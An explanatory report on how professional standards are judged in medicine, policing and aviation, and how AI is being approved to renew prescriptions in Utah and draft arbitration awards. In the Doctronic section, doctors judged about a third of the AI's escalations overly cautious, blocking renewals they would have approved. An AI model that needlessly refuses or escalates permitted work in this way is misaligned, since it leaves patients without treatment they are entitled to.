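Courts have to decide malpractice cases even in fields that haven't settled their standards, because patients still need treatment. In 1954, John Bolam received electroconvulsive therapy for depression at a London hospital. His doctor gave him no muscle relaxant, and the convulsions fractured his pelvis. Some doctors used relaxants routinely, while others avoided them because the drugs carried a small risk of death. In *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the jury found for the hospital after the judge told jurors that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible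 body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree.

A responsible body can be small. In *De Freitas v. O'Brien* (1995), an English appeals court accepted the views of about 11 spinal specialists in a wider field of more than 1,000 surgeons.

In *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added a check by holding that a judge may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, and may ask whether the experts weighed the risks against the benefits. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, had trouble breathing in the hospital. The doctor responsible for him didn't come, Patrick's heart stopped, and he suffered severe brain damage. The case depended on whether a competent doctor who came would have put a tube into his airway. Five experts thought so and three didn't. The Lords expected judges to reject expert opinion only rarely, and Patrick's family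 lost.

Pennsylvania has a similar "two schools of thought" doctrine. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), a patient suffered nerve damage after a surgeon used a tourniquet during an operation on his leg. The state's supreme court held that a doctor may choose between competing treatments if a considerable number of recognized and respected experts support the one chosen. Support from only a few eminent doctors would not have been enough.

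These tests can protect a universal practice that nobody has examined. The US case *Helling v. Carey* (1974) was an exception. Barbara Helling lost much of her sight to glaucoma, which her eye doctors hadn't tested for because she was under 40. Experts on both sides agreed that eye doctors didn't routinely test people that young, but the Washington Supreme Court still found the doctors negligent because the test was inexpensive and harmless. Critics replied that routinely testing young people would produce many false alarms, so the judges may have been wrong about the medicine.

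English and Scottish courts also no longer let medical opinion decide which risks patients must be told about. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor didn't mention it, partly because she thought most women who knew would choose a cesarean. The baby suffered brain damage. In *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about risks that matter to them, even if responsible doctors would not mention those risks. How much risk to accept depends on the patient's own values, so doctors can't settle it by agreeing among themselves.

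Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, applies this body of law to the people who build AI systems. He explains that American courts ordinarily ask whether someone took reasonable care, and a jury may decide that a whole industry's customs were careless. For doctors and lawyers, courts instead ask whether the person followed the customs of the profession. Choi thinks the second test is justified when three conditions hold:

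1. The work requires a lot of judgment because the underlying science is uncertain.
2. Some bad outcomes are unavoidable for the same reason.
3. Society needs the service even though people sometimes get hurt.

Courts can stop deferring to a profession when the conditions that justified deference weaken. Choi notes that some courts have done this with architects and engineers, whom they now judge by the ordinary standard of reasonable care.

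AI developers meet the first two conditions to some extent. They choose many of their training settings by trial and error, and some failures are inevitable. Choi doubted in 2024 that society depended on their services as it does on medicine. He therefore favored temporary strict liability, which would make developers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. He compared this to early aviation, which American law treated as exceptionally dangerous until flying became common. He argued that courts should later apply the professional standard to parts of AI work where experts still disagree, and ordinary reasonable care where they have reached a consensus.

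Choi's proposal is sensible for dividing the cost of accidents, but it would work badly as a test of whether to delegate work to AI. The professional test gives people more freedom where their field is less settled. This is fair to a doctor who must treat a patient before her profession has agreed on how, but a hospital deciding whether to let AI prescribe can usually wait for that agreement.

The *Bolam* test also applies to one decision at a time. If a system chose between two respected treatments by tossing a coin for each patient, each choice would have the support of a responsible body of doctors, but no doctor on either side would defend the system. Its developers would need to pick one treatment, or a rule for choosing between them, and say who had approved that choice.

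### Force and clearly established law

Police officers also make decisions that a court may judge years later. Some federal appeals courts had narrowed the reasonableness test from *Graham v. Connor* by considering only the moment when the officer faced a threat.

The Supreme Court rejected that shortcut in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). In 2016, an officer near Houston stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls on his rental car. When the car began to move, the officer stepped onto its doorsill and fired twice, killing Barnes. The lower courts considered only the two seconds before the shots, when the officer was clinging to the moving car. The Supreme Court held unanimously that judges must also consider earlier events, such as the reason for the stop and what each man had done.

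The narrower test would have been easier to apply consistently, because reviewers would have judged only a few seconds of a recording. It would also have required them to ignore whether the officer should have stepped onto the car. The Court chose the broader test and left open how much an officer's role in creating the danger should count against him, so two reviewers who follow *Barnes* carefully could still disagree about that.

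Under the doctrine of qualified immunity, a person suing an officer for unreasonable force can win damages only by showing that the officer violated "clearly established" law. Earlier cases must have put the question beyond debate, so that any reasonable officer would have known the conduct was unlawful. Of the tests in this section, this one comes closest to measuring directly whether a standard was settled, and it is hard to meet. In *Kisela v. Hughes* (2018), an officer in Tucson shot a woman who was holding a kitchen knife and standing near her roommate. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the shooting was reasonable. It gave him immunity because no earlier case was similar enough.

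A standard can fail this test even when nobody doubts what is right. In *Jessop v. City of Fresno* (2019), two businessmen accused police officers of stealing more than $225,000 while carrying out a search warrant. A federal appeals court granted the officers immunity because no clear precedent established that such a theft violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable seizures. The officers must have known that stealing was wrong, but the judges were checking whether courts had written down a particular rule, which is a poor guide to whether police agree on it.

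The test doesn't help settle the law either. Since *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), judges have been able to grant immunity without deciding whether the officer's conduct was constitutional. When they do, the next officer who acts the same way can again argue that no case forbids it. The doctrine also assumes that officers know the cases. Joanna Schwartz (2021) examined hundreds of California police policies and training materials and found that officers learn the general principles but seldom the facts of the decisions that are supposed to put them on notice.

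Both *Bolam* and qualified immunity protect people from being punished under a standard they couldn't have known. That concern doesn't apply to software, which has no career or savings to lose. Qualified immunity resolves a missing precedent in the officer's favor, but a police department that wanted AI to assess uses of force would have reason to refer such cases to a person.

### Aircraft and the software in them

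Aviation regulators start with a number. For a large airliner, any failure that would probably cause a fatal crash must be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this from past accidents. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 different ways to fail catastrophically, so each one could have only a hundredth of the remaining allowance:

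10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure of 100 was openly arbitrary, but it gave engineers a shared target. They can estimate how often a pump or sensor breaks and calculate the chance that several fail together. But software fails when a situation exposes a mistake in its design, not because it wears out, and no practical amount of testing could show that such failures happen less than once in a billion hours. Even with no failures, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing to be 95% confident, or more than 340,000 years on one machine.

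Aviation regulators judge software mainly by how people develop it. The usual guide is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. Engineers assign software to one of five levels according to how much harm its failure could cause. The most critical level has 71 objectives, the fourth has 26, and the fifth has none. Engineers must trace each piece of code to a written requirement and test it thoroughly. For example, if a program at the most critical level lets the pilot reverse the engines' thrust only when the plane is on the ground and its wheels are turning, testers must show that changing either condition alone can change the result.

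This process has a good record, but it mainly establishes that software meets its requirements, which can themselves be wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a program called MCAS could push the nose down based on data from a single faulty sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem, so it rated the failure as less serious than it was. The software worked as specified, yet two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA had also delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees, whose employer wanted the aircraft approved.

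Machine learning fits this process poorly. A neural network is a small amount of ordinary code that multiplies and adds a very large number of learned values. Testing it on a few images may run every line of that code but reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle other images. Engineers also can't trace each learned value to a requirement, because nobody wrote requirements for individual values.

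European and American regulators have been working out what to require instead. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. It left the most autonomous systems for later and planned a further proposal on applying the specifications to particular parts of aviation. The FAA published a roadmap in 2024 that recommends starting with lower-risk uses and learning from them. The roadmap treats systems that stop learning before they enter service separately from those that keep learning in use, which are harder to approve because they may change after inspectors test them. Neither document is a finished set of rules for certifying aircraft.

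Aviation can therefore have a settled standard for pilots and an unsettled one for machines doing the same job. Airlines and regulators have long agreed on how a crew should handle an engine failure, and their checklists lay out the steps. An instructor could test a neural network against those steps in a simulator. But 1,000 good simulated flights wouldn't show what the network would do in unfamiliar weather or with a damaged sensor, and regulators haven't settled what further evidence would be enough.

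Regulators can, however, use existing methods to approve conventional software when engineers have specified its behavior in advance. The FAA approved Garmin's Autoland this way in 2020. Autoland can choose an airport and land a small plane if the pilot collapses. Approval can therefore depend as much on the technology as on the task.

### Europe's missing technical standards

When the European Union tried to enforce its AI Act, the assurance standards it needed were unfinished. The Act imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, including many used to screen job applicants or in policing, asylum cases and courts. Providers must, for example, ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and use sufficiently representative data. These requirements are open-ended, and the Act relies on technical standards to make them more specific. A company that follows the official technical standards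 is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law.

Choi observed in 2024 that lawmakers had left this work to private standards organizations, which had not yet written anything. The European Commission had asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, to finish by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first large group of high-risk duties was due to apply on August 2, 2026, so companies risked having to prove compliance without an agreed way to do it.

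In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay and gave the missing standards as a main reason. Companies had also lobbied for more time. Under the proposal, the duties would have started soon after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, with final deadlines in case they weren't. The amendment that became law uses fixed dates instead. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline, and moved the duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

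A fixed date gives companies certainty and gives the standards organizations a reason to finish, but the duties will apply on that date even if the standards aren't ready. Waiting for the standards could have delayed the duties repeatedly and left people without the Act's protection in the meantime.

Even finished standards will settle only part of the question. They can specify how to measure a system's accuracy, record its decisions and check its training data. But to test the accuracy of software that helps an official assess asylum claims, someone must still supply the correct answers, and immigration judges like those in Miami would disagree widely about what those are.

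## Medical AI that acts without a doctor in eye screening and prescription renewal

European companies are still waiting for technical standards, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had a detailed one in 2018, when it first authorized AI software to make a diagnosis without a doctor. The software, IDx-DR, looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs. Utah officials had much less to test against when they let an AI system renew prescriptions seven years later.

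### Why diabetic eye disease came early

Diabetic damage to the retina often causes no symptoms until it is advanced, and treatment works best before then. In the 1980s, researchers in the United States followed more than 3,700 patients in the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study. Clinics sent photographs of the patients' retinas to one reading center in Wisconsin, where trained readers graded each eye by comparing the photographs with a set of standard pictures.

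The researchers followed the patients for years, so they could see what each grade led to. Among eyes that hadn't had early laser treatment, about 5% of those with mild disease reached the proliferative stage within a year, compared with about half of those with severe disease. They published the scale and these findings in 1991. If the readers had all been wrong about which lesions mattered, the follow-up could have shown it.

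The reading center was useful to developers too. It had graded photographs by the same written procedure for decades, so a company could have its software scored by outside graders whose methods other researchers already knew.

### The IDx-DR trial

Michael Abràmoff, the eye specialist who founded the company behind IDx-DR, and colleagues (2018) tested the software at ten primary care sites on 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. Clinic staff took the photographs after a short training course. If the photographs were good enough, the software reported either more than mild disease, which meant seeing a specialist, or no more than mild disease, which meant another test in 12 months. The retina specialists in Krause's study had found the boundary between mild and more than mild disease the hardest to draw.

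For the reference standard, professional photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes and scanned the eyes for swelling. Three readers in Wisconsin graded the photographs, and the majority decided. The standard was therefore based on better images than the software had. If the software had been scored against local doctors looking at the same photographs it used, it could have scored well while missing the same problems the doctors missed.

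The researchers had both a software result and a reading-center grade for 819 people. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. After adjusting for how they had recruited patients, Abràmoff and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% set before the trial. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be a little below the target.

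In an ordinary clinic, fewer patients have serious disease than in the trial. Suppose 50 of 1,000 do. At the trial's rates, the software would flag about 44 of them and miss 6, and it would flag about 88 people who didn't need a referral. Two out of three referrals would be false alarms. Each of those patients then sees a specialist who can correct the mistake. Nobody checks the patients the software clears, but the disease usually develops slowly and they are due for another test in a year.

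### What use has shown since

The software's maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore and has said it takes responsibility for the software's errors. The best evidence from later use concerns access. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI exam during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone offered the AI exam completed it, while 22% of the others had an eye exam within six months. The AI exam gave 25 people an abnormal result, which called for a visit to an eye specialist, but only 16 of them went.

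Accuracy is harder to track outside a trial because a clinic learns the specialist's opinion only for patients the software refers, which is the selective-labels problem again. In a Dutch study, van der Heijden and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR on people in a diabetes program and avoided this problem by having three specialists grade everyone's photographs. They scored the software by two published grading systems. It caught 68% of the 73 people who needed a referral by the international scale, and 91% of the 22 who needed one by a European scale.

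The software's results were identical in both comparisons, but its apparent sensitivity changed by 23 points because the two written standards set different thresholds for referral. The higher figure is imprecise because it is based on only 22 patients. The specialists and the software both found the photographs good enough for only 898 of 1,415 people. In the American trial, the software could give a result for 96% of participants.

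Clinics have been slow to adopt this kind of software. In a large database of US insurance claims, Wu and colleagues (2024) found about 15,000 claims for AI exams of diabetic eye disease between 2018 and mid-2023. By comparison, more than 30 million Americans have diabetes.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside particular state rules while a company tests a product. In October 2025, the office and the state's licensing division signed a 12-month agreement with the telehealth company Doctronic that lets the company's AI renew prescriptions. Renewals began in December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), and the state announced the program on January 6, 2026.

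The signed text, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement*, sets out the procedure:

1. The patient proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription database. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a doctor.
3. The AI asks whether the drug still works and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses.
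4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor who works with Doctronic.

Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose.

The agreement lists 192 drugs and supplements, from vitamin E to treatments for high blood pressure, depression and dementia. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is doubtful because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and the office explains in the same memo that a kidney test is relevant to renewing it. The list also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone that doctors adjust using blood tests.

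Doctors' involvement declines over three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase one, the AI drafts and a person signs. From phase two onward, it acts and people audit afterwards.

Published accounts disagree about how the first 250 doctor reviews are counted. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes 250 reviews for each group of medicines, but Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello wrote in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that doctors would review the first 250 patients. The signed text, which refers to the first 250 patients "processed through the system", supports Mello's account. The office's director can amend the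 plan in writing, so reviewers may have used a stricter count in practice.

The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so 250 reviews for each class would make 2,250. With 250 patients overall, doctors would review an average of 1.3 patients per drug, and most of the reviews would be for the most commonly prescribed drugs. Five of the drugs prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. Doctors might review only a handful of patients taking them before the AI could renew those drugs without prior review.

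### Two gates, one without a number

To leave phase one, Doctronic has to report how often its AI approves requests, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The agreement calls these "benchmarks" but doesn't give a value for any of them, so officials couldn't use it to decide whether, for example, 93% agreement from doctors is enough to continue.

Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, sets minimum rates of agreement between doctors and the AI. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. The AI may not renew controlled substances or antipsychotics, and it must escalate if it detects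 suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

Exactly 98% of 250 is 245, so Legion needs at least 246 agreements and can afford four disagreements. Let *p* be the true rate of agreement, meaning the rate doctors would show over a very large number of similar requests, and assume that each request is independent. The chance of passing is the chance of four or fewer disagreements:

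P(pass) = Σ C(250, *k*) × (1 − *p*)^*k* × *p*^(250 − *k*), for *k* = 0 to 4

Here C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* requests the doctors disagree about. The same formula works for the next 1,000 requests, where Legion is allowed up to nine disagreements.

| True agreement | Chance of passing on 250 | Chance of passing on 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | Almost none |
| 98% | 44% | Under 1% |
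| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

A system with true agreement of 97%, below the 98% target, would still pass the first gate about one time in eight. A sample of 250 requests is therefore too small to separate a 97% system from a 98% one reliably, though it would usually reveal a much worse one. The larger sample would almost certainly reveal the shortfall, but by then pharmacies would already have received the system's renewals. A system with true agreement of 99% would fail one of the two gates more often than not, because it has to score above 99% on the second.

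As in the example of the two clinics, software that approves every request can score well because most requests are proper, and using a larger sample doesn't fix this. If a doctor would approve 99% of renewals, such software would pass Legion's first gate 89% of the time. Among 250 patients, it would typically renew prescriptions for the two or three who should have been refused.

The threshold can also penalize caution. If an AI escalates many patients whom doctors would have approved, and each such escalation counts as a disagreement, the easiest way to raise its score is to approve more patients.

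Officials could measure the important mistakes by testing the system on invented patients it should refuse, such as someone on a blood thinner who mentions black stools. If the system caught all of 300 varied cases, officials could be about 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 1% of similar ones. Someone would first have to decide which patients belong in the test, and doctors might disagree about some of them.

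### What the reviews found

Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's two founders co-wrote the study. The main diagnosis matched in only 81% of visits, so the plans must often have matched even when the diagnoses didn't. Urgent care also differs from renewing a long-term prescription.

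The first results on renewals came in May 2026 and showed lower agreement between the AI and doctors. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations. Doctors thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

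Counting both kinds of decision, the reviewing doctor agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases:

0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69 = 0.85

Legion would fail its first gate with that score, but many of the disagreements were harmless. A needless escalation wastes some of a patient's time, but a wrong approval can injure them.

When doctors didn't approve a recommended renewal, they usually wanted more information. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives laboratory results as an example. Asking more doctors to judge the same incomplete file won't settle this kind of disagreement.

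Doctronic has publicized a higher figure, 97% agreement with doctors. In the May data, this is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two doctors found appropriate. The second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first hadn't approved, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. The second doctor must have approved about two-thirds of those cases. Both doctors also worked with Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information the AI had collected, so they might not notice if it had failed to ask a question.

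Even taken at face value, 97% would mean seven or eight disagreements in 250, when Legion is allowed four.

From January through September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, or about a quarter at most. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained these figures, and the radio station KUER published them on October 22, 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic. Either the 72% reported in May left out requests that ended early, or the rate fell sharply.

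In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and someone flagged a safety concern. That is a little over 2% if doctors reviewed only the renewals that the AI completed, or 0.6% if they reviewed all 2,317 requests. A rate of 2% would be serious for a service meant to handle large numbers of routine renewals.

The company has also reported no adverse events. That is reassuring about the program as a whole, but it is little evidence of what the AI would do alone, because in phase one a doctor can stop a dangerous renewal before the pharmacy receives it. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic must report any harm it becomes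 aware of, but if a patient is hospitalized with a bleeding ulcer, the hospital may never connect the ulcer with a renewal or tell Doctronic.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. Some patients would benefit, since doctors considered almost a third of the escalations unnecessary. But each adjustment makes the earlier reviews weaker evidence about the adjusted system, because the doctors agreed with an AI that escalated more often. State officials saw less urgency and called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

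### What the AI doesn't see

Renewing a prescription looks like settled work if the patient's condition hasn't changed, but it is hard to know whether it has. Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's history or situation has changed after six months. He gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

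Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but it doesn't reliably show blood tests, blood pressure, hospital discharge notes or a new diagnosis. The AI has to rely on patients to mention these, and patients may not know that a result matters or that their kidneys are getting worse. In *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, August 2026), Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues wrote that public documents don't show that the system can see test results or doctors' notes, and that rules can't escalate a case based on data the system doesn't see.

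In its May memo, the AI office conceded much of this, including that missing information matters most in managing long-term illness, which is what the pilot does. But it replied that ordinary renewals often happen with little information too. A covering doctor may work through a queue of requests without studying each patient, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the last quantity dispensed. The office also cited an estimate that about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. Some of them may go without a drug they need if renewing it requires an appointment.

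This comparison shows that the AI may be no worse informed than some people who renew prescriptions now, but not that either way of renewing them is safe. A pharmacist's emergency refill is also meant to cover a short gap until someone can reach the prescriber, while Doctronic offers renewals of up to 90 days.

The office considered requiring Doctronic to get each patient's medical records or arrange a video visit. It instead recommended requiring the company only to offer both and to document why a patient declines.

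It proposed stricter rules for particular drugs. It recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the signed list. Before renewing the blood thinner apixaban, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and send any positive answer to a doctor. Patients would also need a doctor's visit at about day 90 and current laboratory results on file. These changes turn some doctors' worries into rules that an auditor can check. They also suggest that the original list was less conservative than the state had believed, although several doctors and pharmacists had reviewed it before the launch.

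The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and damages were capped at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted both provisions removed for renewals because the AI was helping to issue real prescriptions. The signed agreement already preserved patients' right to sue. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, but Jaiswal and colleagues argued that responsibility would still be hard to trace among the company, its doctors, the pharmacy and the state.

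### The medical board's case for suspension

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter urging the state to suspend the program immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgment about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without this judgment patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected to learning of the agreement only after the service was running.

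The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said the program was still in phase one, so a licensed doctor approved every renewal before it went out. They added that practicing specialists had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI asked about most of the things the board had listed, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it didn't meet safety benchmarks. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory.

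The state's answer was a strong reason not to stop phase one. Because a doctor approved every renewal, the immediate risk was probably small, and suspending the program would have ended the reviews that could show how well the AI worked. But the board was mainly concerned about renewal without a doctor. In their account of phases two and three, the officials wrote only that the AI must first show "consistent safety", without saying how safe it would have to be.

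The two sides also disagreed about what renewal involves. Doctronic and the AI office described it as routine work that follows guidelines, while the board described it as a reassessment of the patient. Both descriptions fit some renewals. Renewing a healthy 30-year-old's allergy tablets takes little thought, but renewing prescriptions for an 80-year-old who takes a blood thinner and a water pill may take a lot. The two sides would have had less to argue about if the agreement had covered fewer drugs or set separate conditions for each class of drug.

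Other medical groups supported the board's caution. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board with concerns about the pilot and urged it to press for strong safeguards to protect patients and preserve doctors' oversight. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes doctors who accept the idea of AI prescribing but want it to meet standards like those for a medical license. It also notes that the program's five-member oversight board included no doctors, and that Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought permission from the FDA. Doctronic treats its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, while some experts think it is a medical device that needs federal review, as IDx-DR did.

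Relations improved over the summer. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a long June discussion among the board, the AI office and outside researchers about forming a working group, which the office later set up. The state also began its own review of Doctronic's results, using ten volunteer clinicians. On October 5, Utah announced more health care pilots, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and said outside evaluators would take part, as Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

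## AI in arbitration and policing

Utah released enough about its prescription pilots for outsiders to argue over the results. Arbitration is harder to examine because it is private. Two parties agree to let a neutral person, rather than a court, decide their dispute, and the decision, called an award, usually stays confidential. Police work is more public, but the people it affects have much less say in how officers do it.

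### A draft award and a human signature

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, the largest American provider of arbitration, opened an AI service for construction disputes. According to *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the service was at first limited to disputes between two parties who rely only on documents. A subcontractor seeking payment of an invoice might use it. Developers trained the system on more than 1,500 of the association's past construction awards (Mayer Brown, 2025) and refined it with expert-labeled examples.

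The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the procedure:

1. The claimant describes the dispute online and pays $2,500.
2. The other party has 10 business days to agree to the AI process. If it refuses, the claimant gets a refund, and any arbitration the contract requires goes ahead in the ordinary way.
3. The parties submit arguments, evidence and legal authorities in turn, with 10 business days for each round.
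4. The AI summarizes what they submitted, and they can correct the summaries.
5. The system picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster. Either party can object, for instance because of bias.
6. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons.
7. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it.

After signing the award, the arbitrator may correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties see the signed award but never the draft or the AI's analysis of the main issues. So a losing party can't tell whether the arbitrator changed the draft.

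This is the middle level of delegation, in which AI drafts and a person signs. How much the person contributes is less clear. Under the rules, both parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, but the association states on its website that the AI doesn't decide cases on its own. The $2,500 also has to cover both the association's fees and the arbitrator's pay, so it probably doesn't pay for many hours of reviewing the draft.

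A supporter of the project, writing in the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator*, acknowledges that cynics expect arbitrators to rubber-stamp the drafts. He prefers to believe the arbitrators will be especially careful because they know they are part of an experiment. That may be true of the first few dozen cases, but their care is harder to rely on once the work becomes routine.

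The software can require some of this care by having arbitrators give feedback on the key issues before they turn to the amount of the award. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* for July 2026 list a fix for a fault that had let arbitrators skip ahead. They also warn that one screen may wrongly show that the claimant never submitted a position statement. An arbitrator who relied on the summary without opening the file might miss this mistake.

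### What 1,500 past awards can teach

The service's narrow scope mainly reflects one of the three signs of a settled standard, written rules. A construction contract usually states the price, the deadlines and how to approve extra work, and the parties supply the law they rely on. Without live witnesses, nobody has to judge who is lying. GPT-5's perfect score on the car accident case also suggests that AI can find the intended answer in written legal materials. In *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the association answers "Not yet" when asked whether the service suits complex or subjective cases.

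There is much less evidence that arbitrators agree with one another. Pipkin, one of the system's testers, writes in *From Skeptic to Steward* that experienced construction lawyers tested its outputs and the logic of each step during 2025, and that the developers revised it week after week. The association doesn't appear to have published how often two arbitrators, given the same file, reach the same award. It could find out cheaply by sending each of 50 old files to several arbitrators. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a draft that differs from the arbitrator's view is a mistake or an ordinary difference of opinion.

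Arbitrators get even weaker feedback from outcomes. A building's later condition may reveal who was right about a cracked foundation, but no one routinely reports this to the arbitrator. Courts can overturn awards only on narrow grounds, so an arbitrator could misread contracts for 20 years without hearing about it. Best Lawyers doubts that those grounds are suited to challenging the AI model behind an award.

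Past awards show what arbitrators did, which may not be what they should have done. Suppose a subcontractor claims $60,000, the contractor refuses to pay, alleging defective work, and there is little documentation. If arbitrators have tended to award half the amount in such cases, the AI will learn to propose about $30,000. An arbitrator with the same habit will approve the draft, and the system will look accurate even if the contract entitled the subcontractor to the full amount or nothing. In *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*, the law firm Hahn Loeser asks which cases went into the training set and who won them.

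The awards are also a selected sample of disputes, because parties settle many disputes before anyone decides them. Those settled may include the clearest ones, where the losing side could predict the outcome. A system trained on awards therefore learns only from disputes that both sides thought worth fighting.

Predicting what an arbitrator would do still has some value, since two companies that want a cheap, familiar kind of decision may be content with one like the arbitrator's. But the supporter who called the project a worthwhile experiment also wrote that courts would need proof that AI judges reach the "right" result, and matching past awards can't prove that.

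### Few cases and a ban in California

The association's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, said it had been flooded with requests to use the tool, according to a press report quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). But the service had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel explains in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). There seems to be no later public count of awards, and no public figure for how often arbitrators amend the drafts.

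The association advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions 20–25% faster. It was making these claims before it had any awards to measure, and Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* attributes them to trials. The same article gives the association's projection that a typical small case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40–50%. Parties would have to work faster than the rules require to meet that projection. The rules allow 45 business days, or about nine weeks, for the response, the three main rounds and the award, not counting time for comments on the summaries.

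Even a published amendment rate would be hard to interpret. If arbitrators changed 3% of drafts, the drafts might be excellent or the arbitrators might not be reading them. The association could tell which by having arbitrators decide a random sample of cases before they see the AI's drafts, then comparing their decisions with the drafts.

The service has expanded anyway and now accepts commercial disputes as well as construction ones, though only claims for money. A companion tool, the Resolution Simulator, gives one party a non-binding prediction of how a dispute might end. In Canada, ADR Chambers (2026) has launched its own AI arbitration platform for small disputes.

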